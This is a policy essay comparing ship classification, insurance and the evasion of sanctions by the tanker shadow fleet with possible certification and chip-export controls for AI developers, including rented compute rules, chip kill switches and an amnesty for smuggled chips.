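The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) said that 88 per cent of the underwriters who answered its survey were still willing to insure ships' hulls against war, and that owners were staying away because they feared for their crews. The association represents insurers, who don't want to be blamed for an oil shortage. But three shipping companies gave a similar account, telling reporters that they wouldn't cross, no matter what insurance they had (Carrier Management, 2026).

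In roughly the first three weeks of March, 111 large cargo vessels still went through the strait. The association believed that more than 60 per cent of the traffic was linked to Iran or had its consent, and the westbound ships were largely under sanctions or in the shadow fleet. Even if London insurers had refused all cover, they would have had little influence over these ships.

Insurers could still set conditions for the owners who wanted cover. When the fighting resumed in July, owners made fewer enquiries and some insurers raised their prices, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Marine Insurers May Ban Payments to Iran for Hormuz Transits* reported that insurers might also forbid clients to pay Iran for passage.

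### The shadow fleet

The shadow fleet consists of tankers that carry oil for countries under sanctions, mainly Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and avoid the usual insurers and inspectors. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026) puts the fleet's average age at 22 years, compared with about 13 for tankers in general. Shell companies own most of the Russian part of the fleet, and many of the ships get their class from little-known societies outside IACS.

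Estimates of the shadow fleet's size run from 600 to 1,600 ships, depending on the definition. TankerTrackers counted 1,480 active vessels in December 2025, up from about 600 before 2022. Kaca and Pastucha think at least 700 work for Russia. If the world has about 7,500 oil tankers, as they say, the shadow fleet makes up a fifth of them, though in January 2026 S&P Global reported a broker's lower estimate of 15 per cent.

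Fewer of these ships now have recognised liability cover. S&P Global counted 591 shadow tankers, 60 per cent of them without P&I cover, and a year later, in May 2025, it counted 940, 82 per cent of them without it. The number without cover therefore rose from about 355 to about 770. These figures are uncertain because it is hard to find out who insures a tanker. The Ukrainian research institute KSE (2025) searched 42 public databases and could identify the P&I insurer of only 63.5 per cent of the world's tankers.

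Having an insurer doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for a spill. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) reports that three Russian companies insured about a quarter of the shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in May 2026. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group, estimates that cleaning up a spill in Europe from a typical shadow tanker could cost $859 million. A coastal state can't easily tell whether a Russian insurer would pay that much. Some certificates are worthless. In 2025 Norway's financial regulator stopped Ro Marine, which had no licence to sell insurance, from issuing liability certificates to ships.

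Owners also fake their ships' flags. The International Maritime Organization had identified 587 ships under false flags by November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Some fraudsters run websites for registries that don't exist, and a few ships have claimed the flags of countries with no international registry.

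Classification societies did try to withhold certification. They quietly dropped many of the tankers that carried Iranian and Venezuelan crude, according to Lloyd's List's *Subterfuge shipping investigation*. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Indian Register, a member of IACS, certified Russian ships for a time. But when the United States sanctioned the Russian shipping company Sovcomflot in February 2024, vessels moved to a Russian provider, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

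This has been expensive for Russia. Buyers linked to Russia paid far more than scrap value for over 600 old tankers, and it has had to sell its oil at a discount. But shadow tankers still carried 70 per cent of its seaborne crude in May 2026.

Coastal states have responded by checking insurance papers in the Baltic and North Seas and boarding suspicious ships. On 4 December 2026 more than 20 countries agreed to board more suspicious ships, and some plan to make passing ships report their insurance, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). The agreement gives them no new power to seize a ship. In November an EU naval force confirmed that the tanker Midag was flying a false flag, then let it sail on. The mission had nowhere to take detained tankers, according to a maritime expert quoted in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet”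 has no port* (2026). Another force boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea on 1 December, found that it had no nationality, and released it.

Unlike ordinary class hoppers, many of these owners didn't leave to escape strict surveys. A tanker that carries Russian oil sold above the price cap can't get Western insurance however well its owner maintains it. The same could happen with chips. If BIS refused a certificate to every data centre with a Chinese customer, those data centres would gain nothing by letting an auditor in.

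### The Titan

Owners can evade certification even when no hostile government is involved. On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the head of its operator, OceanGate. The company had chosen not to have the Titan classed. It argued in a 2019 blog post that explaining every new idea to an outside body would slow innovation, and that most accidents come from operators' mistakes.

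The US Coast Guard concluded in its August 2025 report that the disaster was preventable, and listed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection among the main causes.

A classification society would have checked the hull calculations, tested samples of the material, watched the manufacture and attended the pressure tests. It might well have refused to class the hull because it was made of carbon fibre, which had little record in crewed deep-diving craft. Later surveys could also have helped. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from a dive, and the hull's strain readings changed afterwards. The owner of a classed vessel would have had to call a surveyor, but OceanGate kept diving without investigating properly.

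Nothing forced OceanGate to have the Titan certified. It hadn't registered the vessel in any country, and it launched it in international waters from a Canadian ship. It called its paying customers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels, and they signed waivers acknowledging that no regulator had approved the craft. An employee complained to the American workplace safety agency in 2018, without result. Only the customers, who paid up to $250,000 each, could have insisted on a certificate, and they joined the dives without one.

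The case also counts against the idea that people take enough care when they have something to lose, since Rush trusted his own life to the hull. An AI developer could likewise sincerely believe in its untested safety methods and be wrong.

### Who could refuse an uncertified AI operator?

Several kinds of company and official could make an AI certificate a condition of doing business.

| Who could refuse | What the operator would lose | Who could do without it |
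|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | New chips, repairs and software updates | Users of smuggled or Chinese-made chips |
| Cloud companies | Rented computing power | Developers with their own data centres |
| Lenders | Loans secured on chips | Companies with enough cash, and states |
| Insurers | Liability and property cover | Companies that can bear their own losses |
| Export licensing officials | Permission to receive American chips abroad | Operators in the United States, and smugglers |

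Chip makers have the strongest position, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and a rejected customer can't quickly build a substitute. But they make money by selling chips, so they are unlikely to turn away good customers unless the law requires it. The Supermicro allegations also suggest that a seller's staff may help a customer evade the checks.

Insurers probably have the least leverage. The owner of a single ship usually can't afford to lose it, but the developers subject to the strictest rules of the FRONTIER Act have each spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The $300 million of cover reported for OpenAI is 3 per cent of that. A developer of this size could set the money aside and do without the policy, especially now that insurers are excluding AI risks from many policies.

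An export licence has the force of law, but a laboratory that buys its chips in the United States and keeps them there doesn't need one. To cover such laboratories, Congress would have to require a certificate directly, much as SOLAS requires ships to meet class rules or an equivalent.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had got between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips past the export controls and into China by the end of 2025. The range is wide because the people who know the true figure are hiding it. Even the low estimate would fill 58 of Scher and Thiergart's modest clusters of 5,000 chips, though the chips are probably spread among many buyers, and we can't tell from the total whether any one buyer could train a frontier model. On Epoch AI's median estimate, most of China's AI compute isn't smuggled. Much of it is in chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves,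 and the owners of Chinese-made chips need no American approval.

### Rented chips and the Chip Security Act

Until recently, a Chinese company could use advanced Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting them in a data centre abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to these rented chips. If that is right, losing American chips would hurt even a company that can buy Chinese ones.

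The rule also gives auditors a harder job. Counting the servers in such a data centre would not reveal a violation, because the forbidden customer uses them over the internet. Auditors would have to check contracts, payments and login records, but a Chinese company could get around these checks by renting through a front company in another country. Someone would also have to decide how much computing power is "significant".

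The Chip Security Act covers location checks for exported chips. As first introduced in 2025, the bill would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, similar to a shipowner's duty to report damage. The bill was not yet law in early December, when Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

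### Making the certificate hard to do without

Ships need ports and cargoes on every voyage and insurance throughout, but an installed chip needs little except electricity. If BIS and the manufacturers check a certificate only when an operator buys chips, the operator can stop cooperating after delivery and keep them.

Insurers and classification societies would have more influence if they tied the certificate to things operators keep needing, such as the next shipment, repairs, software updates and government contracts. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 chips, and one loses its certificate and can't buy more. If the other doubles its stock every year, it will have four times as many chips after two years. Few companies that hope to compete at the frontier would accept falling that far behind.

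Cutting the operator off from new chips would hurt it commercially without making it safe. At the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years the same 100,000 chips could do work that would have needed 3.6 million at the start. The operator would fall behind its competitors but could still build a more dangerous system than anyone can today.

A stronger option is to design chips that stop working unless their owner regularly renews a digital licence. If renewal required a valid certificate, an operator that lost its certificate would also lose the use of its chips. In 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This objection is serious because one stolen key might disable chips that hospitals and banks rely on, as well as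 smuggled ones. Foreign buyers might also switch to Chinese chips so that Washington couldn't turn off their data centres.

### Do strict gates make things worse?

Critics of strict gates worry that the worst operators will leave the system and escape inspection entirely. The shadow fleet partly supports this. Western diplomats persuaded several weak registries to remove its ships, which RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* counts among the most effective measures so far. But many of the ships then moved to Russia's own flag. CREA counted 107 tankers that had switched since the start of 2025, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026). Navies can't board ships under the Russian flag as stateless. In November, Russia also threatened to act against European countries that interfere with the fleet, as The Maritime Executive's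 *Russia Warns Europe Against Interference With the Shadow Fleet* (2026) reported.

The same pressure that made some tankers harder to police left other ships with false flags or none, which Kaca and Pastucha point out makes them easier to detain. It is hard to say whether the sea became more dangerous overall. Kaca and Pastucha list 25 incidents involving the Russian shadow fleet between 2022 and March 2026, but several were explosions that may have been attacks, and nobody has a complete enough count to compare the fleet's accident rate with that of other tankers.

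A tanker that leaves the system is still visible. It has to pass through the Danish straits to leave the Baltic, and officials can tell which ship to stop by its lack of proper papers. Chips in an undeclared data centre don't have to pass any officials, so driving chip owners out of the system could do more harm than driving out shipowners.

Whether owners would give up the certificate depends on what it costs them. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that counting chips costs about $2.50 per chip a year, and even at ten times that price, no honest company would turn to smugglers to avoid the expense. The owners who gave it up would mostly be those who meant to break the rules, and they would have tried to deceive the inspector anyway.

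Certifying safety practice could cost far more. Suppose a verifier makes a developer delay a training run for three months, and 100,000 chips that cost $5 billion stand idle. If the chips last four years, the delay wastes more than $300 million. To avoid that, a developer might move to a country with laxer rules or train the model secretly. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against a strict safety certificate than against a strict chip count.

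Owners who have left the certified system also need a way to return. According to S&P Global, it is extremely difficult for a shadow tanker to return to ordinary trade, so its owner has little reason to repair it or insure it properly. Kaca and Pastucha suggest lifting sanctions on operators who start to meet international standards, and paying owners to scrap old ships. BIS could similarly let companies declare chips of doubtful origin by a fixed date and place those chips under inspection. It would have to limit this amnesty to companies that could lawfully own the chips. It would also have to offer the amnesty only once, or buyers would keep using smugglers and wait for the next one.
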